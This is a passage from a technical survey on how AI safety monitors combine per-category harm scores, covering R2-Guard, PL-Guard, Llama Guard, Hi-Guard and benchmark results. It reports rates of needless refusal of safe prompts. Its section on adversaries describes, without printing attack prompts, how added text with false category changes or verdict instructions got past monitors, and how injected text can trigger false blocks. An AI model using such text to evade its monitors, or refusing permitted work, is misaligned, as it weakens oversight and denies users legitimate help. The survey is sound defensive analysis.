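where b is a constant. Fitting it means finding the b and the weights that make the labels in the training data most probable. Blocking when p is at least 0.5 is the same as blocking when the weighted scores add up to at least −b. A fitted logistic regression is therefore a weighted sum whose weights come from data.

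Suppose the fit for the invented monitor gives b = −3.5 and weights of 2 for violence, 6 for self-harm, 6 for hate and 8 for weapons. The probabilities are then 0.22 for A (the fight scene), 0.93 for B, 0.94 for C (the threat), 0.08 for D and 0.89 for E, so a cutoff of 0.5 gives the right decision on all five.

This success is not evidence that the formula will work on other messages, because it has five adjustable numbers and was fitted to only five messages. Other weights would reproduce any set of labels for these messages, including one with every decision reversed. The fit also shares a flaw with hand-set weights. Violence has a weight of 2, so it can never reach 3.5 alone, and this limit came from the fitting rather than from anyone's decision.

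*SafetyAnalyst* (2024) combines features describing a prompt's possible harms and benefits into one harmfulness score, using 28 parameters. Sixteen of them are weights for categories of harmful action. Its developers fitted all 28 on 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. Defamation got the highest category weight, ahead of self-harm and harm to children. A fitted weight measures how much a feature helps to separate those 500 prompts, not how bad the harm is, so the order differs from how most people would probably rank these harms.

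The developers also kept every parameter between 0 and 1. Without this limit, a fit can give a category a negative weight, so a higher score for that harm would make a block less likely.

Fitting can reduce double counting. If the graphic violence score rises and falls with the score for its parent category, violence, the fit should give it weight only for the information it adds. Fitting can also discount a category that doesn't matter to the application. Baszta's vulgarity score caused many of the false positives on HateCheck-PL, and a rule fitted to that test's labels could give vulgarity little or no weight. But when two scores are closely correlated, it is hard to tell from the data how to divide the weight between them, so two samples of the same traffic can produce quite different weights.

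Plain logistic regression doesn't learn interactions. A violence score of 0.6 adds the same amount whether the weapons score is 0 or 0.9. A developer can add the product of the two scores as another input so that the rule can learn that the two together are worse than their sum. Fourteen categories have 91 such pairs, and the developer needs enough examples of each to estimate its weight.

A fitted rule also depends on the traffic it was fitted to. If harm is rarer in real traffic than in the training data but nothing else differs, lowering b makes the same correction as Elkan's conversion between mixes of messages. The weights are harder to correct. If the hateful posts in the training data usually contain swearing, the rule will rely partly on vulgarity and may miss politely worded hate in other traffic.

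A fitted rule can miss a rare kind of harm entirely. Krishnan and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict four risk levels from the words of their suicide-forum posts, not from moderation scores. It never predicted passive thoughts of suicide, a level with only about 43 training examples, but its overall accuracy was still the second highest of the methods they tested.

### How R2-Guard relates the categories

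*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) tries to account for relations between categories when combining their scores. It takes category scores from existing monitors, along with an initial overall "unsafe" score, and uses logical rules to adjust the overall score. A direct rule links a category to the verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe". An indirect rule links two categories, such as "self-harm/instructions implies self-harm". Each rule has a weight, and a message can break a rule but incurs a penalty for doing so.

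The mathematics comes from Markov logic networks, which consider every combination of true and false statements about a message. Each combination is called a possible world. With n statements, including "unsafe", R2-Guard gives each world μ the value

F(μ) = ∏ [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(∑ wⱼ × 1[μ obeys rule j]).

Here pᵢ is the score for statement i, and μᵢ is 1 if the statement is true in that world and 0 if not. The product on the left treats the scores as independent probabilities. The term on the right multiplies that product by e^w for every rule the world satisfies. The final probability of "unsafe" is the total value of the worlds where "unsafe" is true, divided by the total for all worlds.

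Take one category with a score of 0.6, an initial unsafe score of 0.48, and the rule "category implies unsafe" with a weight of 2. Since e² is about 7.39, the four worlds have these values:

| Category | Unsafe | Product of scores | Obeys the rule? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208 | Yes | 1.537 |
| False | True | 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 | Yes | 1.419 |
| True | False | 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 | No | 0.312 |
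| True | True | 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 | Yes | 2.128 |

The two unsafe worlds total 3.547 and all four total 5.396, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.48 to 0.66.

It could not have fallen. The only world that breaks the rule is one where the category is true and the message is safe, so a positive weight penalizes only the safe side. In general, the rule multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by

1 / (1 − p × (1 − e^(−w))),

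which is never below 1 when w is positive. In the example it is 2.08. Several direct rules multiply the odds one after another. Indirect rules can change how far the probability rises, but while the direct weights are positive they can't push it below the initial score. If the initial score for a harmless message is too high, these rules do nothing to lower it. A higher cutoff may still let the message through.

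Small scores accumulate here as they do in a noisy-OR. With a weight of 2, one category score of 0.05 raises a combined score of 0.48 only to 0.49, but 14 such scores raise it to 0.63. As the weights grow, the multiplier for a category with score p approaches 1 / (1 − p), and the product of the (1 − p) terms is the noisy-OR's chance of no violation.

R2-Guard can catch messages like C through the same accumulation. Kang and Li's running example describes a woman who, after a drunken night with a stranger, wants to injure herself to numb the emotional pain. The message scores 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for self-harm/intent, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for "unsafe". An OR rule at 0.5 would allow it, while R2-Guard raises its unsafe probability to 0.63.

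Indirect rules remove only part of the double counting between nested categories. The fight scene scores 0.62 for violence and 0.40 for graphic violence. A noisy-OR of those scores gives 0.77, but if they are calibrated, the correct answer is 0.62. Adding an unbreakable rule that graphic violence implies violence removes the impossible world in which only graphic violence is true. Rescaling the remaining worlds to add up to 1 gives a 0.73 chance of at least one violation. This is still too high because R2-Guard starts by treating the scores as independent, and the rule corrects only one consequence of that assumption.

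The later conference version, Kang and Li (2025), also includes rules that make categories exclude each other, such as "self-harm/intent implies not self-harm/instructions". A high weight on that rule would be a mistake, because one message can both state an intent to self-harm and ask for a method.

The number of worlds doubles with each category, so fourteen categories plus "unsafe" make 32,768 worlds. Kang and Li therefore sort related categories into groups and process one group at a time, passing the updated unsafe probability to the next group. Groups of five, five and four need only 160 worlds. If no rule links categories in different groups, the result is exactly the same as without grouping. In their tests, grouping cut the average reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per message, with the same average AUPRC.

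### R2-Guard against the highest score

Kang and Li compared R2-Guard with the highest score from the same component models: OpenAI's moderation model, Meta's Llama Guard and ToxicChat-T5. The table shows AUPRC on six datasets.

| Dataset | Highest score | R2-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| ToxicChat | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| XSTest | 0.810 | 0.878 |
| Overkill | 0.879 | 0.921 |
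| BeaverTails | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.653 | 0.758 |
| Mean | 0.816 | 0.869 |

R2-Guard ranks messages better on all six datasets. The largest gain is on TwinSafety, which Kang and Li built themselves from pairs of similar safe and unsafe sentences. Excluding TwinSafety lowers the average gain from 0.053 to 0.043.

Some of the gain may have little to do with relations between categories. The three component models may use the scale from 0 to 1 differently, and the maximum tends to come from whichever model generally scores higher. A rule that blends the models more evenly could rank messages better even if it used no information about how self-harm relates to its subcategories. The AUPRC figures also don't give R2-Guard's false-positive rate at any cutoff.

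In their pseudo-learning method, Kang and Li draw category scores at random and discard combinations that contradict an indirect rule, such as a high score for a subcategory with a low score for its parent. They treat each remaining combination as a simulated message and label it unsafe if its highest category score exceeds 0.5. These training labels follow an OR rule, so a model that fitted them perfectly would make the same decisions as the OR rule at 0.5.

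The simulation also produces few safe examples to learn from. It draws scores for five unrelated categories evenly between 0 and 1, so 97% of the simulated messages have at least one score above 0.5.

On ToxicChat and BeaverTails, the two datasets with suitable training data, weights learned from simulated labels worked about as well as weights learned from real ones. Kang and Li present this as an advantage because it avoids the need to label data. It also suggests that R2-Guard's lead over taking the maximum score comes more from the model's structure, in which moderate scores reinforce each other and the initial unsafe score, than from anything it learned about real messages. A noisy-OR or a simple average of the same component scores would have been a useful comparison.

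### The comparison that few researchers have made

An experiment to isolate the benefit of learning the combination would keep one monitor's category scores fixed and change only the rule, from taking the maximum score to using a fitted combination. Few such experiments exist. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 trains a new monitor, which changes both the scores and the rule. R2-Guard comes close to this design, but it merges three monitors and dates from 2024.

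In a 2026 study, Krishnan and colleagues compared a maximum with a weighted sum of OpenAI's self-harm scores, but they set the weights by hand instead of learning them from data. They also combined whole models without training the combination. A majority vote of three language models had an average F1 of 0.542 over the four risk levels, below the 0.562 of the best single model. A hand-written rule that used moderation scores and ratings of clinical risk factors had an average F1 of 0.393. They call a learned combiner "the natural next step" but did not test one.

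A developer can run the missing experiment privately at little cost, using saved category scores for a labelled sample of the application's traffic. The developer splits the sample into three parts: one to fit the learned rule, one to set both rules to the same false-positive rate, and one to compare how much harm each rule catches.

### Written rules over uncertain facts

Some later systems keep R2-Guard's logical rules but use them differently. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model judge facts about a request and its reply, such as whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses, and whether the context is benign. Each fact gets a score based on the relative probabilities of the model answering "True" and "False". ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, then applies rules that the researchers wrote with help from GPT-5.5 and checked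 by hand.

PL-Guard bases its decision on the strongest single rule instead of the combined probability that any rule applies. Chatterji and colleagues chose this because a detailed policy has many rules, and many weak matches could otherwise add up to a violation that no single rule supports. The final step, after the probabilistic logic, is again a maximum with a cutoff of 0.5.

PL-Guard also has rules for needless refusals. If one of these rules reaches the cutoff and no safety rule does, the system instructs the main model to answer helpfully. R2-Guard's direct rules have no equivalent, since they only push the result towards "unsafe".

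Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. The main model, Phi-3, wrote the final reply under each method, and a separate language model judged it.

| Method | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
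| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard let through one harmful answer where the judge let through 12, but it refused 36 safe prompts where the judge refused 13. By Hu's cost formula, if half the traffic is harmful, PL-Guard is the better choice when a harmful answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless refusal. If only 5% of the traffic is harmful, a harmful answer has to be more than about 32 times as bad.

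More detailed rules helped a little. Increasing the number of facts from 4 to 16 cut harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5%, a difference of three prompts, and increasing it to 24 changed neither error rate. A developer can inspect the score for every fact and see which rule led to the decision. But a person has to write the rules, and the method doesn't adjust them when they are too strict.

*ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a guard that checks the actions of AI agents using rules with learned weights. The guard groups its rules by the action they govern, so each check involves only the relevant ones. According to the paper, the raw probability of a world is usually unstable, and applying a cutoff to it directly may cause many false positives.

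### A verdict first and the categories afterwards

A language model that processes the whole message can in principle take its context into account, unlike a rule that uses only category scores.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained *Llama Guard*, one of the first widely used monitors of this kind. The developer gives it a list of categories with their definitions, followed by the conversation. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", lists the violated categories on the second. The probability of the first word is the monitor's score.

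A language model generates text in order, so it outputs "unsafe" before it names any category, and the list on the second line can't have been an input to the verdict. The list may still be accurate, but the model adds it afterwards, whereas under an OR rule the named category is the reason for the block. As with FlexGuard, a developer also has only one score to adjust for all the categories.

Llama Guard can judge one category at a time if the developer lists only that category, and the first-word probability then works as that category's score. The developer can combine these scores with any rule, but a taxonomy of 14 categories needs 14 runs per message.

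This depends on the monitor ignoring harms that the developer leaves out. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to do this by removing categories from the list in some examples. When they removed every category that a message violated, they changed its label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorize them. Some categories had very little data, however. Only 89 of the 13,997 labelled prompts concerned suicide and self-harm, and they used a quarter of the full set for testing.

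Later monitors rely more heavily on the written policy. The monitor in *SingGuard* (2026) has a default taxonomy of more than 80 detailed risk types, which a developer can narrow, expand or replace when using the monitor. The monitor in *RSafe* (2025) reasons about a stated policy before giving a verdict. Its training rewards the right verdict and format but does not check whether the reasoning is sound. Reasoning can also keep a developer from adjusting the cutoff effectively, because the verdict probabilities may cluster near 0 or 1, as *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found.

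The written policy can itself contain a combining rule, such as the maximum in the *FlexGuard* rubric. That rubric also gives a reply at least 21 points unless it clearly refuses, stays purely abstract or is unrelated to the risk. Under the strict cutoff of 20, that one sentence in the instructions determines whether many borderline replies are blocked.

Krishnan and colleagues compared a language model's direct verdicts with weighted moderation scores on the same posts. Claude Haiku 4.5, given a psychiatrist's written criteria, had an average F1 of 0.562 over the four risk levels, against 0.395 for the weighted scores. The same psychiatrist also labelled the posts, which gave the language model an advantage. But on the simpler task of separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones, which corresponds to a single decision to block or allow, the weighted scores did slightly better,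 with an F1 of 0.860 against 0.836.

### Hi-Guard filters first and classifies later

In *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal Moderation via Policy-Aligned Reasoning and Hierarchical Labeling*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe Hi-Guard, a system for moderating posts with text and images, which they tested on a live social platform. A model with 2 billion parameters first sorts posts into safe and risky. A model with 7 billion parameters then reads the risky posts along with the platform's rules, writes out its reasoning, and either answers "No Risk" or chooses a category in four steps, from a broad domain such as "Minor" down to a specific behaviour such as "Underage Drinking".

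Hi-Guard flags a post only if both the filter and the larger model classify it as risky. This AND rule has the opposite weakness to an OR rule. The larger model can clear a harmless post that the filter flagged, but it can't catch a harmful post that the filter passed, because it never receives that post.

At each step, the training reward gives the larger model 1 point for the right label and deducts points for choosing a sibling, meaning another label under the same parent. The penalties are 1, 2, 4 and 8 from the top step to the bottom, and unrelated errors score 0. By the published formula, a model that gets three steps right and picks a sibling at the fourth averages −1.25, which is worse than landing in a different branch. Li and colleagues designed the reward this way because siblings are the easiest labels to confuse. But confusing two risky siblings doesn't change whether the platform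 flags the post, so they added a separate, heavier penalty for confusing safe and risky posts.

The researchers tested each part of the design on 10,000 posts from categories the system had seen in training and 7,000 from categories it had not seen.

| Version | Accuracy, seen | Recall, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 72.8% | 72.5% | 62.7% | 52.8% |
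| With the filter | 83.3% | 73.4% | 79.2% | 54.2% |
| With platform rules added | 84.3% | 78.7% | 81.6% | 54.7% |
| With the four-step labels added | 85.6% | 77.8% | 83.8% | 53.1% |
| With the new reward added (Hi-Guard) | 86.5% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 59.4% |

The accuracy figures overstate performance because 80% of the posts in both tests were safe, so a system that flagged nothing would be 80% accurate. Recall, averaged over the risky categories, is more informative, and it falls from 80.5% to 59.4% on unseen categories. Putting the rules in the prompt raised recall on unseen categories by less than half a percentage point, so a written definition evidently did not replace training examples.

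Li and colleagues also ran Hi-Guard on 10% of the platform's content for ten days. Recall was 79.1% and average precision was 51.1%. The share of content that needed human review fell by 56%, to 0.24%. The precision figure counts a post flagged under the wrong category as a mistake, so the decision to flag was probably right more often than that.

Five professional moderators preferred Hi-Guard's explanations to those of two simpler versions in 73% of comparisons, all on posts that the models had classified correctly. A preferred explanation isn't necessarily the reason for the verdict. In one published example, Hi-Guard evaluated a studio photograph of children in summer clothes. It wrote that it was unclear whether the post contained any risk, advised caution, and then named a specific violation. The label was correct, but it didn't follow from the explanation.

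### When the criterion changes and the verdict doesn't

A developer who raises a cutoff knows exactly which scores will stop causing blocks. Rewriting a policy for a language model gives no such certainty. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether verdicts change when they should. They asked four models to judge the same texts by three criteria, one at a time:

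- Appearance: whether the text contains prominent offensive wording.
- Intention: whether the author has a harmful aim, as opposed to quoting or criticizing.
- Demonstration: whether the text itself contains instructions or vivid detail that someone could copy.

Existing datasets have only one combined label, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate each text from 0 to 10 on six factors, without showing it the criteria. Fixed formulas then turned the ratings into labels. For example, a text is unsafe by intention if it scores above 3 for both harmful theme and approval of the harm, and its approval score is more than 2 points higher than its score for the author's neutrality.

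The most revealing cases are texts that are safe under one criterion and unsafe under another. A model passes a case only if its verdicts under both criteria are right. A model that gives the same answer under both always fails, and one that guessed at random would pass 25% of the time. The table shows how often each model passed when the correct verdicts under intention and demonstration differed.

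| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

On ToxicChat, all four models did worse than coin flips, although their accuracy on the dataset's original labels was between 90% and 94%. One user asked how to kill someone and get away with it. The question shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, so it is unsafe by intention and safe by demonstration. Llama labeled it unsafe on both criteria. Gemini tended to make the opposite error on ToxicChat, detecting only 16% of the texts that were unsafe by intention.

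The models did better when one of the two criteria was appearance. GPT-5.2 passed 58% to 86% of the cases that set appearance against demonstration. Offensive wording is easier than a bad motive to separate from usable instructions.

Some of the failures could be due to errors in the derived labels. Five people labelled 200 of the texts, and their majority label agreed with the derived label 84% of the time for intention and 98% for demonstration. If the majority was always right and the label errors were independent, both derived labels would be correct for about 82% of texts, so a perfect model would pass about that often. Label errors on that scale can't account for pass rates of 6% to 17%.

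The criteria may also have been ambiguous to the models, since the human annotators agreed with each other only 71% of the time on intention. A moderation policy written in ordinary language has the same ambiguity. A developer who changes the policy can check the effect by running the old and new versions on the same messages, including some that only one version should block.

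## When an adversary targets one category

Most detection rates are averages over a test set, weighted by how much of each harm its builders chose to include. But an adversary who doesn't care which harm they cause can look for the category the monitor handles worst, and one who wants a particular harm cares only about how well the monitor detects it.

### What has to fail

Under an OR rule, a harmful message passes only if every category that should flag it fails to. A threat that counts as both violence and hate therefore gives the monitor two chances to catch it. The weapons request, B, gives the monitor only one, because B scores at most 0.05 outside its own category. B passes if its weapons score is too low, however well the monitor detects hate.

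Rules that combine scores have other weaknesses. The table uses the rules and cutoffs from earlier sections to show how low the main score of B or E (the hateful post) must fall for the message to pass if its other scores stay the same.

| Rule | B passes if its weapons score (0.71) is below | E passes if its hate score (0.90) is below |
|---|---|---|
| OR, shared cutoff of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| OR, separate cutoffs | 0.30 | 0.60 |
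| Weighted sum, cutoff of 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.945 |
| Average, cutoff of 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Noisy-OR, cutoff of 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The weighted sum guards well against weapons requests, which have the largest weight. But it already lets E through without any effort by an adversary, and it would also let through a purely violent threat. Under the average, B is exactly at the cutoff, so any drop in its score lets it through. The noisy-OR's high cutoff leaves little margin when all the harm is in one category.

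These rules would block different shares of harmless messages, so the table is not a ranking. It shows that averages and sums are weakest against harm concentrated in one category, while the OR rule is weakest against harm spread thinly over several, as in the threat, C.

With severity cutoffs, a monitor can detect a harm and still allow it. Under Azure's default setting, a message that is certainly violent passes if the model rates its severity as low when it should be medium. If a rule requires both high probability and high severity to block, a harmful message passes when the model underrates either one. An AND rule like Hi-Guard's allows a harmful post if either of its two stages misses it.

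A learned rule can fail even when every category score is right, for example if it relies on swearing to recognise hate or gives a harm category a negative weight.

A language model that reads the message and combines the categories itself is also vulnerable to false statements in the message about the categories. Those statements can't change arithmetic that runs outside the model, but they may still affect the scores used in that arithmetic.

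### An average of 90%

Suppose a monitor has ten categories, equally common in its test set. It detects 50% of harmful messages in one category and 94.4% in each of the other nine, so its average is 90%. Out of 1,000 harmful test messages, it misses 100, half of them in the weak category. If an adversary sends 1,000 harmful messages in that category, the monitor misses 500.

Repeated attempts help the adversary further. With three independent attempts, at least one would pass 87.5% of the time in the weak category and about 16% of the time in any other. Rewordings of the same request aren't independent of each other, so the real figures are probably lower, but the gap would remain large.

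If the weak category is rare, it barely lowers the average detection rate. If a monitor misses every message in a category that makes up 1% of harmful messages but detects 90% of the rest, its average is still 89.1%.

### How uneven monitors are in practice

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDSET-X*, tested 19 monitors on a benchmark also known as Poly-Guard. It covers eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. The researchers extracted more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents. Language models then wrote messages that broke specific rules, and edited each one slightly to make a harmless counterpart.

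The table shows detection rates for six of the monitors on YouTube's 18 categories. Impersonation is the worst category for all six.

| Monitor | Average | Hate speech | Child safety | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.8% | 100.0% | 80.9% | 65.3% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 88.3% | 97.0% | 85.6% | 76.0% |
| LLM Guard | 81.8% | 99.2% | 80.5% | 47.3% |
| MDJudge 2 | 81.7% | 92.6% | 69.9% | 41.3% |
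| Aegis Defensive | 72.2% | 99.3% | 71.8% | 21.5% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.8% | 97.0% | 45.9% | 0.0% |

WildGuard has a slightly higher average score than Granite Guardian, but its worst-category score is almost 11 points lower. A developer worried about adversaries might therefore prefer Granite Guardian, though its advantage may come partly from flagging more of everything. On Instagram's categories, Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 53% of safe posts on average, compared with 38% for WildGuard.

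Detection also varies widely between domains. Llama Guard 4 detected 75.9% of the harmful cybersecurity messages but only 3.4% of those that broke rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Some of these failures occur because the monitor doesn't cover the harm. A monitor built for chatbots may have no category for impersonating a YouTube channel, and its developers may never have intended it to. Missing coverage doesn't explain why Aegis Defensive detected child safety harms 27 points less often than hate speech. An adversary benefits from a gap in detection whatever its cause.

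An upgrade can also worsen detection in one category while improving the average. From the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4, the average F1 over Instagram's 23 categories rose from 0.575 to 0.605, but F1 fell from 0.679 to 0.554 for violent threats and from 0.744 to 0.694 for child sexual exploitation.

Poly-Guard records only each monitor's final verdict, so it can identify weak categories but can't show whether a different rule for combining scores would have improved them. Its safe messages deliberately resemble harmful ones, so the false-positive rates would probably be much lower on ordinary traffic.

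### Poly-Guard's attacked messages

Some of Poly-Guard's harmful messages include extra text meant to get them past a monitor. This text may contain a false statement that the list of categories has changed, an unrelated problem to distract the model, or instructions to return a particular verdict. Kang and colleagues refined the added text automatically, using feedback from models. They then tested five of the strongest monitors, using only messages that all five had caught without the added text.

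| Monitor | Average share that passed | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% (finance) | 35.6% (GDPR) |
| LLM Guard | 64.5% | 33.2% (finance) | 99.1% (GDPR) |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% (finance) | 89.2% (education) |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% (law) | 97.0% (code) |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 92.8% | 67.4% (EU AI Act) | 99.7% (education) |

Every figure in this table would be zero without the added text. The subject can matter a lot, since attacks on LLM Guard succeeded three times as often with GDPR messages as with financial ones.

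WildGuard held up best by far, but it is also the most likely of the five to flag harmless content. On Instagram, it wrongly flagged 38% of safe posts, while the other four flagged between 19% and 22%. The attack test used only harmful messages, so it doesn't show whether WildGuard resists the attack or just tends to flag more messages in general. Adding the same text to harmless messages would help distinguish the two.

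The monitors resisted attacks better in categories that the EU AI Act prohibits than in those it regulates less strictly. WildGuard let through almost nothing in the prohibited group. Kang and colleagues suggest that this is because the more serious violations have clearer meanings and the others get less attention in training. But "serious" here reflects legal status, and the prohibited practices include manipulation and some uses of biometric data, so the finding may not carry over to weapons or self-harm.

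### R2-Guard's attack test

R2-Guard adjusts an overall "unsafe" score using logical rules about the categories. In 2024, Kang and Li compared it with a rule that takes the highest score from the same three component models. They tested both under six attacks on AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts. On average, R2-Guard detected 98.7% of the prompts and the maximum rule detected 74.7%.

This is weaker evidence for learned combinations than it looks, because every prompt was harmful and both methods used a fixed cutoff of 0.5. A rule that flagged everything would have detected 100%. Even with no attack, R2-Guard detected 100% and the maximum rule 88.3%, so almost half of the 24-point gap existed without the attack.

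The rest of the gap could have the same cause. R2-Guard's direct rules push the unsafe score up, so its scores may be higher overall and could stay above 0.5 even if an attack lowered them by as much as it lowered the maximum rule's scores. One could test whether the logic itself adds resistance by lowering the maximum rule's cutoff until both methods flag the same share of harmless prompts, then repeating the attacks.

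R2-Guard's lead over the maximum rule was smaller against two further attacks, which rewrite the whole prompt. R2-Guard detected 58.1% against one and 37.5% against the other, compared with 55.7% and 27.8% for the maximum rule. Including these attacks lowers R2-Guard's average to 86.0% and the maximum rule's to 66.5%. Kang and Li point out that rewriting can make a prompt less harmful, for example by turning a gun into a water gun. Allowing such a prompt may be correct, but it counts as a miss in the test.

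One attack cut the detection rate of OpenAI's moderation model, one of the three component models, from 64.5% to 6.8%. The maximum rule still caught 80.2% because the other two models often flagged what OpenAI's missed. If the three models' misses had been independent, it would have caught about 92%. The models evidently missed some of the same inputs, so an OR across them gave less protection than their separate detection rates suggest.

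Later tests give little reason to expect near-perfect detection under attack. Kang and Li both worked on Poly-Guard, but its 19 monitors do not include R2-Guard, so the benchmark neither confirms nor refutes the 2024 result. Attacks in Poly-Guard did get past strong monitors in every domain. Karne's 2026 experiment, unlike the R2-Guard test, controlled the false-positive rate. In that experiment, combining monitors with an OR rule did no better on softly worded harmful requests than using the best single monitor.

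### Making a system refuse harmless work

An adversary may also want to trigger the monitor. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that exploit false positives to block other people's legitimate requests. The attacker either inserts adversarial text into those requests or tampers with the data used to fine-tune the safeguard. According to the paper, inspecting the user's software and configuration files can remove the threat. The paper also recommends that developers test safeguards for both false positives and misses.

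The OR rule makes this easier because one high category score is enough to block a question. Suppose text inserted by someone else raises the violence score of the ordinary question, D, from 0.10 to 0.80. The OR rule then blocks D with either the shared cutoff of 0.5 or the separate violence cutoff of 0.7. Under the weighted sum, D still passes because its total rises only from 0.042 to 0.112.

But the weighted sum allows D because violence has little weight, and it allows a real violent threat for the same reason. The scores don't show who wrote the alarming text or why. A combining rule that readily acts on one high score is also easy to trigger with one.

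A developer can reduce the problem without changing the rule. If an assistant reads a web page for a user, the system could score the page and the user's request separately, then drop a flagged page and keep the request. This adds a monitor call and could miss harm that appears only when the two are read together. Tracking blocks by category takes less computation. A sudden rise in one category's blocks, without a matching rise in confirmed violations, would suggest either sabotage or a bad cutoff.

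### What the remedies cost

When categories overlap, another category can catch a harmful request that a weak one misses. Ovalle and colleagues measured this for Iris Content Guard by comparing the score for each request's labelled category with the highest of all 14 scores, at the same cutoff.

| Labelled category | Missed by its own score | Caught by another category |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 25 | 12 |
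| Illegal activities | 37 | 11 |
| Chemical weapons | 64 | 3 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 24 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | 24 | 0 |

Sexual content overlaps with sex crimes, and illegal activities overlap with fraud, so when one category's score missed a message, a related category's score often caught it. For the three weapons categories, other scores caught only 5 of 112 misses. Overlap helped least in these categories, where a miss could do the most damage. Adding a category also adds false refusals, unless the system already blocks every message the new category wrongly flags.

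Adding a general harm score to the specific ones can help cover categories that have no close neighbour. Suppose the weak category's score detects half of its violations and the general score detects 60% of them. Blocking a message when either score passes its cutoff then detects 80% if their misses are independent, but could detect as little as 60% if their misses overlap heavily. If the specific categories together block 5% of harmless messages and the general score alone would block 1%, the combined system blocks between 5% and 6%. A developer who can't accept any increase has to raise cutoffs elsewhere, which may create a new weakest category. The general score may also be weak on the same rare harms if it was trained on the same data.

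A stricter (lower) cutoff is the most direct way to strengthen a weak category, but Iris's results suggest it can block many more harmless messages. When Ovalle and colleagues let Iris flag up to 10% of safe requests instead of 5%, its detection rate on harmful ones rose from 78.6% to 88.6%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 10,000 messages include 100 harmful ones, so the change catches 10 more of them and wrongly blocks up to 495 more harmless messages, or about 50 for each extra catch.

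Lowering the cutoff for chemical weapons alone should block far fewer harmless messages than lowering every cutoff, but those messages would come mostly from people with ordinary questions about chemistry. In a category that ranks messages poorly, a lower cutoff also tends to block more harmless messages for each extra violation it catches. On ordinary traffic, a false-positive budget might therefore do more good in other categories. But when an adversary sends more harmful messages to the weak category, a given score there is more likely to mean a real violation. A lower cutoff also makes the category easier to trigger on purpose.

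Reporting the worst category's detection rate alongside the average does not by itself cause false refusals. For Iris, the report would show detection rates of 61.1% for chemical-weapons requests and 78.6% overall. But a developer can raise the worst category's rate by flagging more messages, so the report should also give the false-positive rate of the complete rule.

The lowest of many measured detection rates also tends to be lower than that category's true rate. If 14 categories each had a true detection rate of 80% and 100 test messages, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 73% by chance. Reporting the number of messages in each category lets readers judge how much of a gap could be noise. Before accepting more false refusals to fix the apparent worst category, a developer can test it again on new messages to see whether the weakness is real.

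## Comparing monitors whose categories differ

Developers train monitors on different taxonomies, and every test set has its own, so a monitor can lose points for following its own policy correctly. For example, Llama Guard has a category for guns and illegal weapons, but Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity, does not. Inan and colleagues described this problem when they compared the two in 2023, and it still has no standard solution.

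Researchers can match the categories by hand, as Markov and colleagues tried to do, but Inan and colleagues saw three problems with this. Some categories have no counterpart. Perspective, for example, has no category for self-harm. Other categories match only loosely, so matching them is subjective. And even when categories match perfectly, the line between allowed and forbidden content can differ.

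Sójka, a Polish monitor described in *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026), counts attacks based on sexual orientation as hate. RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark presented in *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), counts the same attacks as insults, because it does not treat sexuality as a protected trait in Singapore. Their sexual categories also differ. RabakBench's includes "Let's talk about how condoms work", while Sójka's covers only graphic descriptions and requests for erotic material.

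### Three ways to use someone else's test set

Inan and colleagues used three scoring methods to compare monitors despite their different categories. In the invented example below, the same scores can look good or bad depending on the method.

| Message | Test set's label | Monitor's hate score | Monitor's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful post | Hate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Threat to a neighbour | Violence | 0.85 | 0.90 |
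| Request for a weapon | Weapons | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| News report quoting a slur | Harmless | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary question | Harmless | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The simplest method takes the highest score over the monitor's own categories and ignores which category produced it. All three harmful messages score above both harmless ones, so the AUPRC is 1. It would still be 1 if the monitor had misclassified the weapons request as hate.

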